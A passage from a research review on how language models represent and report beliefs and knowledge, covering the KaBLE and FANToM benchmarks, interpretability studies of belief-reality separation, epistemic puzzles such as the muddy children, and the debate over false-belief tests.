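The experiment with instructions is therefore the better evidence for task confusion, because the instructions affected every model tested. But it used only one benchmark, and each test was a single message. An instruction given at the start of a long conversation might lose its effect. The experiment also included no closed frontier models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may behave differently.

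### How models separate a believed value from the real one

If task confusion explains the failures, a model should represent both the belief and the fact internally and sometimes use the wrong one. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how open models of 7 and 14 billion parameters keep the two separate. They gave the models short prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and had them complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true. The models mostly gave the right colour in both cases.

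The researchers copied small parts of a model's internal state from one prompt into another and watched how the answer changed. This revealed two separate components:

- A value slot holds the colour. Copying its contents from a prompt with a different colour changes the answer to that colour. A slot that the researchers identified using questions about Anna's belief worked almost as well on questions about reality, so it doesn't mark a colour as believed or real.
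- A router determines which colour the model reports. The researchers copied this part from a prompt about another object with another colour. A model that was going to report the real colour of Anna's cup now reported the colour Anna believed it to be, and never the colour from the other prompt.

Removing the router for belief from OLMo-2-7B, an open research model, lowered its accuracy on questions about the character's belief from 96% to zero. Removing an unrelated part of the same size had almost no effect. When the sentence to complete was just "The cup is", without "Anna thinks" or "in fact", models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. Models seem to report reality unless something in the question directs them to a belief.

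This fits task confusion well, because a model could hold both the user's belief and the fact, and "Do I believe that p?" might not direct it to the belief. But Steele and colleagues tested characters' beliefs, not users' beliefs, and their prompts stated the real colour. In KaBLE, the model has to recognise from its training that the claim is false. So the study shows that models of this size can separate belief from reality, but not that this ability is what fails when a user states a false belief.

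Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Mechanist*, because their prompts set a person's belief against a fact the model learned in training. Mechanist is a system of AI agents that designed and ran the experiments. It studied attention heads, the components that each compute their own attention weights, in Pythia-1B, a small research model. Switching off one head lowered accuracy on what a person believes from 86% to 34%. Switching off a different group of heads, which helps the model stick to the facts when someone believes otherwise, lowered accuracy about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about the person's belief to 100%.

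That last result suggests that the model's knowledge of the facts was competing with its ability to report the belief. In one test, the prompt stated that the speaker believed hydrogen had atomic number 3 and then asked what the speaker thought. The model answered 1, the true value, which is nearly the error seen in KaBLE. Strengthening the head for reporting beliefs changed the answer to 3. However, Pythia-1B is far weaker than current chatbots, and the overall benefit of strengthening heads shrank from 15.3 points in a model with 410 million parameters to 3.5 points in one with 2.8 billion.

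There is also some evidence that models connect what speakers say about the world with what those speakers believe. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including several from the Qwen 3.5 family, on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence could be true, but it is absurd to assert, because someone who says that it is raining implies that they believe it. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. The models generally judged these sentences to make less sense than ordinary ones. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentences more often, by 40 points without reasoning and 53 points with it.

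But the models may simply have known about Moore's paradox. Some, including the Qwen models, mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues also asked models what they would say in various situations, and then, given each statement, which situations the speaker might be in. The two sets of answers didn't match, and the researchers concluded that the models were applying a remembered rule rather than reasoning about the speaker. A model could apply such a rule and still lose track of what a real user believes.

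### Is it a fair question?

Perhaps "Do I believe that p?" is such an odd question that it is reasonable to interpret it as "Is p true?" An idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans gives this objection some support. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) explains that someone who wonders whether they believe there will be a third world war usually thinks about the state of the world rather than examining their own mind. If people answer questions about their own beliefs by considering the facts, models trained on human writing may have learned to do the same.

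However, Evans was describing how people find out what they themselves believe, while KaBLE's question is about the user's belief, not the model's. Even a user who followed Evans's method would consider the facts as they see them and answer "yes". *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief* points out that a person can also learn what they believe by remembering what they sincerely told a friend that morning. A model answering KaBLE's question has the same kind of evidence, since the user stated the belief one sentence earlier.

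The objection that a good assistant should correct falsehoods also has some force. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure malaria gains little from hearing that they believe it. People so readily assume that correction is the goal that Scimex's press summary, *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, reported the KaBLE result backwards. It says the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", whereas Nature Asia says the models corrected users instead of acknowledging what the users believed.

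But many kinds of help require both abilities. A patient who believes her medicine is poisoning her may stop taking it. Her clinician has to recognise this belief to anticipate what she will do, and know that it's false to treat her well. Nature Asia notes that acknowledging a patient's false belief is often important for diagnosis and treatment in mental health care. Josep Curto, who teaches business intelligence at the Open University of Catalonia, told Science Media Centre Spain that fact-checking by default makes models less safe and less effective in therapy and legal advice.

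Telling models never to check facts would be a poor general solution. Nguyen and Salim warn that their instruction could be used to stop a model from correcting misinformation. It might suit a note-taking assistant, whose user wants an accurate record of what they said, but not an assistant that answers medical questions.

Tutoring needs both abilities too. If a student adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, a tutor has to know the correct method and work out which wrong rule the student is following. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) notes that language models are worse at identifying reasoning that contains a misconception than at identifying correct reasoning.

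Training can teach a model about misconceptions without making it worse at the subject. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to imitate a single student with particular misconceptions became worse at solving problems unless its training data also included correct examples. A model trained on the range of misconceptions a tutor would meet across many students kept its accuracy, but it needed much more data for each misconception.

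## What "know" implies, and knowledge about knowledge

To confirm that someone believes a claim, a model has to ignore whether the claim is true, whereas "know" implies that it is true. KaBLE also tests this inference, and the models of 2024 were uneven at it. Progress since then is harder to judge than progress on belief, partly because KaBLE scores "know" only when the claim is true.

### What follows from "James knows that Mary knows"

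Suppose a speaker we trust says, "James knows that Mary knows that the pharmacy is closed." Let J p stand for "James knows that p" and M p for "Mary knows that p", so that the whole sentence is J M p. A competent reader can draw three conclusions:

- J M p → M p (what James knows is true, so Mary does know that the pharmacy is closed)
- M p → p (what Mary knows is true, so the pharmacy is closed)
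- J M p → J p (James can work out the previous step for himself, so he also knows that the pharmacy is closed)

The conclusion about James needs a little more than factivity. He also has to know that M p implies p and combine that with his knowledge of M p. Standard epistemic logic guarantees this with a rule that people know whatever follows from what they know. Real people often miss such consequences, and the philosophers Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick rejected the rule in its general form. Still, this inference is very simple. If James said, "Mary knows it's closed, but I don't know whether it is", we would think he had misunderstood the word "know".

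None of these implications hold for "believes". James can believe that Mary believes the pharmacy is closed and be wrong about what she believes. He may also think that she is wrong about the pharmacy.

KaBLE tests each conclusion with a separate question. After "James knows that Mary knows that p", the model must say whether p is true (verification), whether Mary knows that p (confirmation) or whether James knows that p (awareness). A simpler question has only one knower: "I know that p. Is it true that p?"

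### Results from 2024 and 2025

Suzgun and colleagues report that models averaged 92.1% accuracy on true claims when the user introduced them with "I know" and 85.7% without such a phrase. They see the difference as a sign that models rely too much on surface cues instead of reasoning about truth.

That seems a bit harsh. A listener who trusts the speaker should be readier to accept a claim after "I know", so some of the 6.4 points could come from models correctly treating "know" as factive. Or models may accept a claim more readily whenever the user has just asserted it, with or without "know". KaBLE includes the question "p. Is it true that p?", so comparing answers to it with answers to the "I know" version should show any effect of "know" itself.

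Models differed much more on nested knowledge. When asked whether p was true, GPT-4o got 95.0% of the true claims right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 35.8%, about what guessing among three options would give. Claude had been slightly better than GPT-4o at confirming users' false beliefs, so skill with "believe" evidently didn't carry over to "know".

GPT-4o's 95.0% isn't strong evidence that it understood the inference, though. KaBLE's true claims are well-documented facts, so a model can answer every question correctly by ignoring James and Mary and checking whether the claim is true. Claude's score is more informative because it is much lower than that strategy would produce. Mentioning two people who knew the fact seems to have made Claude less willing to accept it.

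The 2025 version of the study added newer models, and performance still varied between models. According to Dolan, Gemini 2 Flash did well on nested knowledge while others struggled. Dolan also describes inconsistent reasoning behind correct answers. Sometimes a model argued that p must be true because people can only know true things. At other times it dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant and looked up the fact. Both lines of reasoning lead to "yes", so the score can't distinguish them.

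### A score of 0% or 100%

The 2024 preprint gives conflicting scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the awareness question (whether James knows that p). For true claims, the score is 0% in the text and 100% in the table.

The two figures probably use different scoring rules. On their leaderboard, Suzgun and colleagues accept both "Yes" and "Undeterminable" for this question when the claim is true. If the table follows that rule and the text counts only "Yes", both figures can be correct, but only if Claude always answered "Undeterminable", because any "Yes" would have raised the 0% and any "No" would have lowered the 100%. Claude's low verification score is consistent with this, since that question accepts only "Yes" and a model inclined to answer "Undeterminable" would do badly on it. A misprint is also possible, and only the individual answers could rule it out.

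The choice of rule matters a lot for claims about progress. Here are two imaginary successors to a model that always answers "Undeterminable":

| Model's answers about James | Only "Yes" counts | "Yes" and "Undeterminable" count |
|---|---|---|
| Older model: always "Undeterminable" | 0% | 100% |
| Successor A: always "Yes" | 100% | 100% |
| Successor B: "Yes" 60% of the time, "No" 40% | 60% | 60% |

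Under the strict rule, successor A improves from 0% to 100%, but under the lenient rule it doesn't improve. Successor B gains 60 points under the strict rule and loses 40 under the lenient one. Worse, a reader who took the older model's score from the text and scored a newer model by the table's rule could report a rise from 0% to 100% even if the two models gave identical answers.

The strict rule fits the logic better, because James needs only one easy step to get from Mary's knowledge to his own. The lenient rule allows for people who don't take that step. Publishing how often a model chose each of the three options would let readers apply either rule.

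### Why a false "I know that p" has no right answer

A user who says "I know that p" when p is false has said something false. If the next question is "Is it true that p?", a model must either accept the user's statement and answer "yes" or rely on its own information and answer "no". Suzgun and colleagues therefore set no correct answer for this question or for the three nested questions.

Their decision is reasonable, but it removes the cases that would best reveal whether a model understands "know". Three ways of handling "I know that p. Is it true that p?" give the same answer when p is true:

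| Way of answering | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore "I know" and check the fact | Yes | No |
| Trust the user, because people can only know true things | Yes | Yes |
| Check the fact, and conclude that a user who is wrong doesn't know it | Yes | No, and the user only believes it |

Only the last of these combines the factivity of "know" with the facts. Dolan reports that the models in the 2025 study rarely reasoned this way about false claims. They usually tried to verify the claim, or rejected it without pointing out that nobody could know it. This describes what the models wrote, with no accuracy figure. A model can also answer well without commenting on the verb, as people normally do when they correct someone.

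A different question, whether the user knows that p, would have a right answer. If the user says "I know that p" when p is false and then asks "Do I know that p?", the answer is no. If the user instead says "I believe that p" and asks "Do I believe that p?", the answer is still yes. A model that answers both questions by checking whether p is true would get the belief question wrong, and one that repeats whatever the user says would get the knowledge question wrong.

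Testing models on claims they can't look up would also help. For example, a model could tell only from the verb that "Mary knows that her brother is in Leeds" implies that he is there, while "Mary believes that her brother is in Leeds" doesn't.

### Factive wording in newer tests

We found no published results that test "know" in either of these ways on the models of 2026. Nguyen and Salim tried 18 ways of introducing a claim, but "know" was not among them. Other studies come close by testing wording that presupposes that a claim is true.

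In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) replaced each of 3,462 facts with a falsehood, such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. They gave these to 18 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. A model counted as persuaded only if it then denied the real fact and affirmed the falsehood.

Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" shifted models toward the false claim more than most other wordings did, while reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" shifted them less. Factivity predicts this difference, because "remember" usually implies that what follows is true. But the command form could explain the difference instead of the verb, and sentences with no factive verb, such as "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London," also shifted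 models toward the false claim. Larger models generally stayed closer to the real facts than smaller ones.

Questions can take a claim for granted too. "Why does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" presupposes that it does. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures factual accuracy on a five-level scale of how strongly the question presupposes the claim. These are the results at the two ends of the scale:

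| Model and setting | Weakest presupposition | Strongest presupposition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, thinking off | 59.5% | 44.9% | −14.6 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 70.6% | 54.5% | −16.1 points |
| Qwen 3 8B, thinking off | 68.0% | 61.6% | −6.4 points |
| Qwen 3 8B, thinking on | 68.2% | 67.3% | −0.9 points |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off | 71.1% | 65.6% | −5.5 points |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking on | 72.2% | 69.0% | −3.2 points |
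| GPT-5 Mini, minimal effort | 72.3% | 66.6% | −5.7 points |

Every model did worse when the question presupposed more, but the size of the drop varied widely. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, lost about 15 points with or without thinking, while Qwen 3 8B lost almost nothing with thinking. The decline wasn't always steady. GPT-5 Mini fell to 58.2% at the second-strongest level of presupposition, then partly recovered at the strongest. These figures combine true and false claims, so they don't show how often a model accepted a false claim. But they suggest that a user who confidently takes a false claim for granted could still mislead some models from 2025.

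The non-factive verb "think" also affects models' answers. People often say "Bo thinks the shop is open" when they doubt it or know that it's closed, and models seem to have learned this habit. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this as the reason models lean towards attributing a false belief when a story's last line contains "thinks". The effect was about equally strong in small and large models. Trott and colleagues also found it in people, at a size well within the range they measured across 41 models.

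A habit like this is different from understanding what the verb implies. "Thinks" often accompanies false claims, but it doesn't imply that they are false. Similarly, a model could learn that claims after "knows" are usually true without learning that they have to be.

### Puzzles about what others know

In some puzzles, solvers must use what other people know to work out a fact they can't observe. In a small version of the muddy children puzzle, two children can each see the other's forehead but not their own. Only the girl's is muddy. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks them, in rounds, whether they know if their own forehead is muddy.

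1. The girl sees that the boy is clean, so she must be the muddy one. She says that she knows.
2. The boy sees a muddy girl, so the announcement alone doesn't tell him whether he is muddy too. He says that he doesn't know.
3. In the next round, he reasons that if he were muddy, she couldn't have been sure about herself. She was sure, so he is clean.

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models versions of the puzzle with ten people. Some used well-known stories like this one, and others used the same logic in new settings, such as gymnasts who know everyone's qualifying result except their own. The researchers asked about the first round in which the answer could be worked out, so "I don't know" was always wrong and random guessing would score about 50%.

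GPT-4 got 52% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle and GPT-5 was essentially perfect, but Claude Opus 4.6 got only 46%, even though it was released later, in 2026. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, which severely handicaps a model that doesn't think before it replies. Claude Opus 4.6 can think first only when its thinking option is on, so its score probably reflects answering without thinking.

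The researchers then let each person see only a random selection of the others. This table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a model's "yes" and "no" answers are right with the share of actual "yes" and "no" cases it identifies. A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin would give about 0.5.

| Model | Known story, sees everyone else | New story, sees everyone else | Known story, sees only some | New story, sees only some |
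|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The models had hardly any trouble with the new stories as long as everyone could see everyone else, so they had not simply memorised the answers to famous puzzles. But a model can solve the ordinary puzzle with a formula, by counting muddy foreheads without considering what anybody knows. If k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy children know they are muddy in round k − q + 1, and the clean children know they are clean one round later.

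Puzzles with partial views have no such formula. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models had been matching puzzles to a familiar pattern and have limited ability to reason about knowledge itself. They point out that the same first-principles procedure solves both versions: list the possibilities and cross out those that conflict with what people said they knew.

The procedure is much longer in the partial version, though. The announcement in these puzzles, that at least eight of the ten people have the property, leaves 56 possibilities, and the solver has to work out who would have known what in each of them. A model could understand the idea and still lose track of the possibilities. Some models scored worse than a coin toss, which suggests that they often answered "I don't know", a milder failure than drawing the wrong conclusion. For future work, the researchers propose letting models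 record the possibilities with an external tool, which would help separate errors in tracking them from errors in reasoning. All four models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A question can also mention several people's knowledge without requiring any reasoning about it, as KaBLE's verification question does. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) examines this problem in story-based tests and defines a question's effective order as the number of nested perspectives needed to answer it. The same fourth-order question can have an effective order of four in one story and only one in another, and many questions in existing benchmarks have a lower effective order than their wording suggests. On new questions checked for effective order, four models answering without special help averaged 73.5% accuracy at first order and 20.0% at fourth.

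## Tracking who knows what in a conversation

Everyone hears every announcement in the muddy children puzzle, but in ordinary conversation people arrive late or step out, and the others have to remember what they missed. The models of 2023 were bad at this. The best models of 2026 are much better, though still not as good as people, and they have the most trouble listing everyone who knows a particular fact.

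### How FANToM works

Most of the evidence comes from FANToM, a test by Kim and colleagues in which people leave and rejoin a conversation. It contains 256 small-talk conversations and about 10,000 questions. Language models wrote the conversations and drafted the questions. Crowd workers then checked them, and the researchers removed the roughly 8.6% of question sets that a worker marked as wrong.

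In an invented example, Priya tells Tom and Leila that she is moving abroad in March. Tom leaves to take a phone call. While he is out, Leila asks where Priya is going, and Priya says, "Lisbon." Tom returns and asks what he missed. "Just travel plans," says Leila, and they talk about airport queues.

The model reads the whole conversation, including the part Tom missed. It then gets three kinds of question about where Priya is moving:

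- **Belief:** "Where does Tom think Priya is moving?" The right answer is that he doesn't know. The model either answers in its own words or chooses between that answer and "Tom believes she is moving to Lisbon".
- **Answerability:** "Where is Priya moving? Who knows the correct answer to this question?" The model has to find the answer and then work out who heard it, which is Priya and Leila.
- **Information access:** "Priya is moving to Lisbon. Who knows this?" The answer is again Priya and Leila, but the model no longer has to find the fact for itself.

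The second and third kinds of question each come in two formats, a request for a list of names and a yes/no question about each person. Belief questions also come in two formats, so there are six types of question.

A model that takes the shortcut of matching words will tend to choose the wrong belief option, which is designed to share more words with the conversation than the right one. Listing whoever is present at the end is also an unreliable way to identify who knows something. In one of the published examples, Hazel describes her investments and leaves to look after her pet, and then Alec arrives. A list of those present at the end would leave out Hazel, who knows about her investments, and include Alec, who doesn't.

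### Right in one format and wrong in another

Suppose a model gives these answers about Priya's move:

| Question | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Tom think Priya is moving? (two options) | He doesn't know | He doesn't know |
| Who can answer "Where is Priya moving?" | Priya, Leila | Priya, Leila |
| Can Tom answer it? Can Priya? Can Leila? | No, yes, yes | No, yes, yes |
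| Who knows that Priya is moving to Lisbon? | Priya, Leila | Priya, Leila, Tom |
| Does Tom know it? Does Priya? Does Leila? | No, yes, yes | No, yes, yes |

Eight of the nine answers are right, but the model has contradicted itself about Tom, so it gets no credit for this conversation under the all-correct score.

Real models showed the same inconsistency. In 2023, GPT-4 chose the right belief option 73.3% of the time, but it listed the right people for only 37.8% of answerability questions and 36.4% of information-access questions. The graduate students who took the test scored 93.8%, 90.6% and 90.6% on the same three question types. Someone who knows what Tom missed can use that knowledge to answer questions in any format, as the students evidently did.

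### All-correct scores from 2023 to 2026

| Who answered | Year of test | All-correct score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 12.3% |
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 2023 | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o, told to think step by step | 2025 | 40.7% |
| o1-preview | 2025 | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 37.9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 2025 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 67.4% |
| Graduate students | 2023 | 87.5% |

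The 2025 figures come from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), and de Haan and colleagues later reproduced many of them. The 2026 figure comes from Lukas Frei's rerun, in which Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%.

The scores measure nearly the same thing, but not exactly:

- The 2023 model scores are for short extracts, about 14 turns long on average. They leave out the belief question that models answer in their own words. Including it lowers GPT-4's score from 12.3% to 8.2%. Giving GPT-4 the full conversations, without that question, lowers it to 4.5%.
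- The students answered only the belief question with two options and the two list questions. Eleven of them worked through 32 sets and got everything right in 28. The researchers thought it redundant to ask them the yes/no questions as well, which is reasonable, but it gave the students fewer chances to slip.
- The 2025 scores are for 64 short conversations, and a model had to get every question about an extract right. That may include the belief question in the model's own words, which would make the score stricter than the one from 2023. The reasoning models also got extra formatting instructions, without which they scored much lower.
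- Frei illustrates the all-correct rule with a scenario of five questions, which suggests the 2023 version of the score, but his test also includes answers in the model's own words.

The usual baseline of 12.3% is also less reliable than it looks, because the same version of GPT-4 scored 4.1% when the researchers tested it again in October 2023. GPT-4's 26.6% with step-by-step thinking is a fairer baseline, since the 2026 models can all think before they answer. Measured from that score, GPT-5.5's improvement is about 41 points instead of 55, which is still very large.

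Progress between those dates was uneven. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4 when both answered directly. De Haan and colleagues say reasoning models have their clearest advantage over other models on FANToM, and suggest that the other models' inconsistency shows up in the all-correct score. But their table omits GPT-4o's score when it was told to think step by step. That score was 40.7%, higher than R1's and higher than the full o1 model's at every effort setting (28.3% at low to 37.9% at high). So adding one instruction to GPT-4o produced most of the apparent advantage.

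Small reasoning models did especially badly. At high effort, o3-mini answered every answerability question correctly in 35.8% of sets and every information-access question in 33.3%, but its all-correct score was 1.9%. Most of the percentages in that study are multiples of 1/53, so 1.9% was probably a single set. Either o3-mini rarely got both kinds of question right in the same set, or it got the belief questions wrong in nearly all the sets where it did.

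Newer models may also have been trained on FANToM's questions, which have been public since 2023. In the original study, Kim and colleagues trained Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model, on some of the conversations, and its all-correct score on topics left out of that training rose from 0.1% to 53.7%. Accidental exposure would probably have a smaller effect than this deliberate training on the right answers, but it could still explain some of the improvement since 2023.

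### Working out what each person heard

The 2025 study also offers a clue to what the models were doing wrong. Its main subject is a method called thought-tracing, which makes a model follow one person through the conversation before it sees any question:

1. The model splits the text into steps and works out what the person perceived at each one.
2. It writes four guesses about what the person is thinking.
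3. It weights each guess by how well it explains what the person says or does.
4. It updates the guesses as the conversation goes on, and then summarises them in notes that it can use when the questions come.

In the Lisbon example, the notes about Tom would record that he was out of the room when Priya named the city. With such notes, GPT-4o's all-correct score rose from 11.1% to 41.5%, about the same as with step-by-step thinking alone. With both notes and step-by-step thinking, it reached 54.7%, the best result in the study. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 1.9% to 45.3% with both.

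The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the step of asking what the person had seen or heard, GPT-4o's score fell by 17 points and Gemini's by nearly 21. Treating all four guesses as equally likely didn't lower GPT-4o's score and lowered Gemini's by less than six points. The perception step was therefore the most useful part of the method, as well as the simplest.

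This resembles the earlier finding about users' false beliefs, where a one-sentence instruction removed most of the errors. In both cases the models could do much of what the test required but often didn't unless the prompt led them to. These results are for models from 2024, though, and the errors that remain in 2026 models may have other causes.

### What the 2026 models still get wrong

Frei tested 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets. He chose them to preserve the full test's mix of conversation lengths, simpler and more complex belief questions, and facts that a person had missed or had access to. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the answers. The original study had used text matching and a measure of sentence similarity, which can misjudge an answer in the model's own words. The smaller sample and new grader make the comparison with 2023 less exact.

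He describes two types of error. The first is ignoring that somebody arrived late. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador and how it changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins afterwards and describes his own experience. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew Josue's story. This is the classic FANToM mistake, and it's hard to defend because nothing in the conversation told Nathaniel that story.

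The other type is requiring explicit proof that someone has taken something in. In Frei's example, Tatianna joins Cheyenne, Jada and Cash and describes using her own difficulties to help others. Jada responds that this turns a challenge into an opportunity. In Frei's view, GPT-5.5 was too cautious about what Cash now believed, because it required an explicit statement even though Cash had heard the whole exchange. On list questions, the same caution makes models leave out people who should be included.

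The second error is easier to excuse. Cash can hear Jada if he is in the room when she speaks, but he may not be listening or may not agree with her. FANToM's questions about who knows something count hearing it as knowing it, which is how people normally talk. A model that required proof would irritate users by repeatedly offering to tell people things they had just heard, but it would be less likely to assume wrongly that someone had received important news.

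When models list who knows something, they can include people who missed the information or leave out people who know it. In 2023, they mostly made the first error. Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step thinking reduced it but made most models more likely to leave out people who knew. Frei describes a fairly persistent tendency to list too few people. The second error may therefore have partly replaced the first, as can happen with false-belief stories when a model starts to presume that everyone is mistaken. Frei gives examples but no counts of each error, so it is unclear how far the balance has shifted.

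### When the model's answer is defensible

Some answers counted as wrong may be reasonable. In one conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition.

According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't, because she wasn't there when he explained it. The model answered that Collin believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer seems at least as good as the key's, because if Collin thinks he is talking to Elena, he will expect her to remember the tradition. The model attributed a false belief to Collin, which a theory of mind test is supposed to reward.

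The way FANToM was written probably explains the mix-up. A language model wrote the conversations, and whenever someone joined one, the researchers' prompt described that person as coming back after leaving. Newcomers therefore say things like "I'm back" even when the extract doesn't show them there earlier. Alec says this in the conversation about Hazel's investments, so a careful reader could wonder whether he had already heard about them.

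A commenter on the rerun argued that such cases are competing explanations rather than simple failures, because the answer key is based on who had access to the information, while the model may be following the conversation according to who people think each other are. Frei agreed and suggested that tests should evaluate a model's reasoning as well as its answer. That would help with Collin and Nina, where the reasoning makes the answer understandable. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, and a plausible explanation can lead evaluators to excuse a real mistake.

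Faulty answers in the key probably don't explain most of the remaining errors. In 28 of 32 sets, the students agreed with the key on every question they answered. If a large share of the key were unreasonable, the students should have disagreed with it more often. GPT-5.5 failed about a third of its sets and the students failed an eighth, so some of the model's failures are almost certainly real. But 32 sets is a small sample, and a perfect score may not be a sensible target.

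### Models released since the rerun

A search in December 2026 found no results on FANToM's all-correct score for models newer than those in the rerun. Two studies from autumn 2026 used parts of the test in other ways.

In *ABACUS*, Wang and Zang (2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at maximum reasoning effort. For each of 100 conversations, they chose one person, one fact that person knew, and one fact that person had missed. In the Lisbon example, Tom knows that Priya is moving abroad but missed where she is going. A model that always says people know things, or always says they don't, will get one fact in each pair wrong.

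| Kind of question | Single questions right | Right about both facts |
|---|---|---|
| What the person believes | 84.5% | 70% |
| Whether the person can answer a question | 73.5% | 52% |
| Whether the person has the information | 73.0% | 50% |

Kimi K3 answered all six questions about a person correctly in 35% of conversations. That is close to R1's score in the earlier table, but Wang and Zang warn that their measure differs from FANToM's official one. If the errors had occurred at random, Kimi K3 would have scored about 21%. The errors therefore cluster in particular conversations, which may be unusually hard or, like Collin's, have a questionable answer key.

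*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,805 two-option FANToM questions. GPT-5.6-Luna, a small OpenAI model from 2026, got 72.2% right, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 61.8%. A November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 beat both with 77.6%. That score doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could follow a conversation well, since an earlier 2023 version had an all-correct score of 0.1%, or 3.7% with step-by-step thinking. But the newer models' lower scores do suggest that small, cheap models haven't improved as the best ones have.

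### Why lists are harder

In Frei's rerun, the 2026 models did much better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing who could answer a question or who had a given piece of information. They still scored well below the students on the lists. GPT-4 had the same weakness in 2023, so the problem has persisted through several generations of models even as scores rose.

List questions are harder partly because a model has to be right about everyone in the conversation, and FANToM's sets involve about four people on average. GPT-4 scored 85.9% on the yes/no questions for answerability and 90.3% on those for information access. If it had been equally reliable about each person on a list, and its errors had been independent, it would have got about 54% and 66% of the lists right. It actually got 37.8% and 36.4%. The comparison is rough because the yes/no scores are F1 scores rather than accuracies,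 but the gap is large enough to suggest that lists cause additional difficulty.

One plausible cause is that a yes/no question makes the model consider each person separately. "Does Tom know this?" directs attention to Tom and raises the possibility that he doesn't, while a model asked for a list has to account for that possibility without a prompt. The answer options in a belief question help similarly, because one of them is often that the person doesn't know.

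The list format can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 wasn't asked to write lists and still did worse on questions about who knew something than on questions about what someone believed. Deciding whether a person knows a fact seems to be harder for models than choosing between two descriptions of that person's belief, and making that decision for everyone at once is harder still. In practice, an assistant is more likely to face the harder version. If Priya asks it to tell everyone who hasn't yet heard about Lisbon, it has to work out that this means Tom.

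## False-belief stories and their altered versions

The Sally-Anne story, with two characters and one marble, is simpler than FANToM's conversations, in which several speakers come and go. Leading models have answered questions about the story almost perfectly since about 2023. Researchers disagree about how strongly this suggests that the models can reason about false beliefs, because small changes to the story have often made the same models fail.

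### The dispute of 2023

In February 2023, the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski released a preprint called *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. The published version has a more cautious title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), and uses 40 tasks. Each task consists of a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character is not mistaken, and reversed copies of all four. A model passed a task only if it got all eight stories right. A model guessing between two answers would pass a task about once in 256 tries.

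Older models passed none of the false-belief tasks. The last version of GPT-3, from November 2022, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023, each passed 20%. GPT-4 passed 75% in June 2023, matching the performance of six-year-old children in earlier studies.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman replied to the preprint within weeks, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He altered the kinds of story that the November 2022 model could pass, in ways he thought would not trouble a person. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still answered that she would believe it held chocolate. In other versions, a friend told the character what was inside, or the question was about the person who had moved an object. The model kept giving answers that fitted the original story.

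Ullman argued that researchers should be sceptical by default and give such failures more weight than a high average score. If a model passes only the familiar version, its right answers may come from something other than an understanding of beliefs. The argument depends on the changes being trivial for people, which Ullman assumed.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked that assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They first gave standard false-belief stories to people and to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an older Meta model, with 15 separate chats for each model. The people and the models all scored at or near the maximum, including on newly written stories. They then tried alterations like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly, as he had found, but 757 human participants also failed half of the alterations. Those people presumably have a theory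 of mind, so failing an altered story can't by itself show that a model lacks one.

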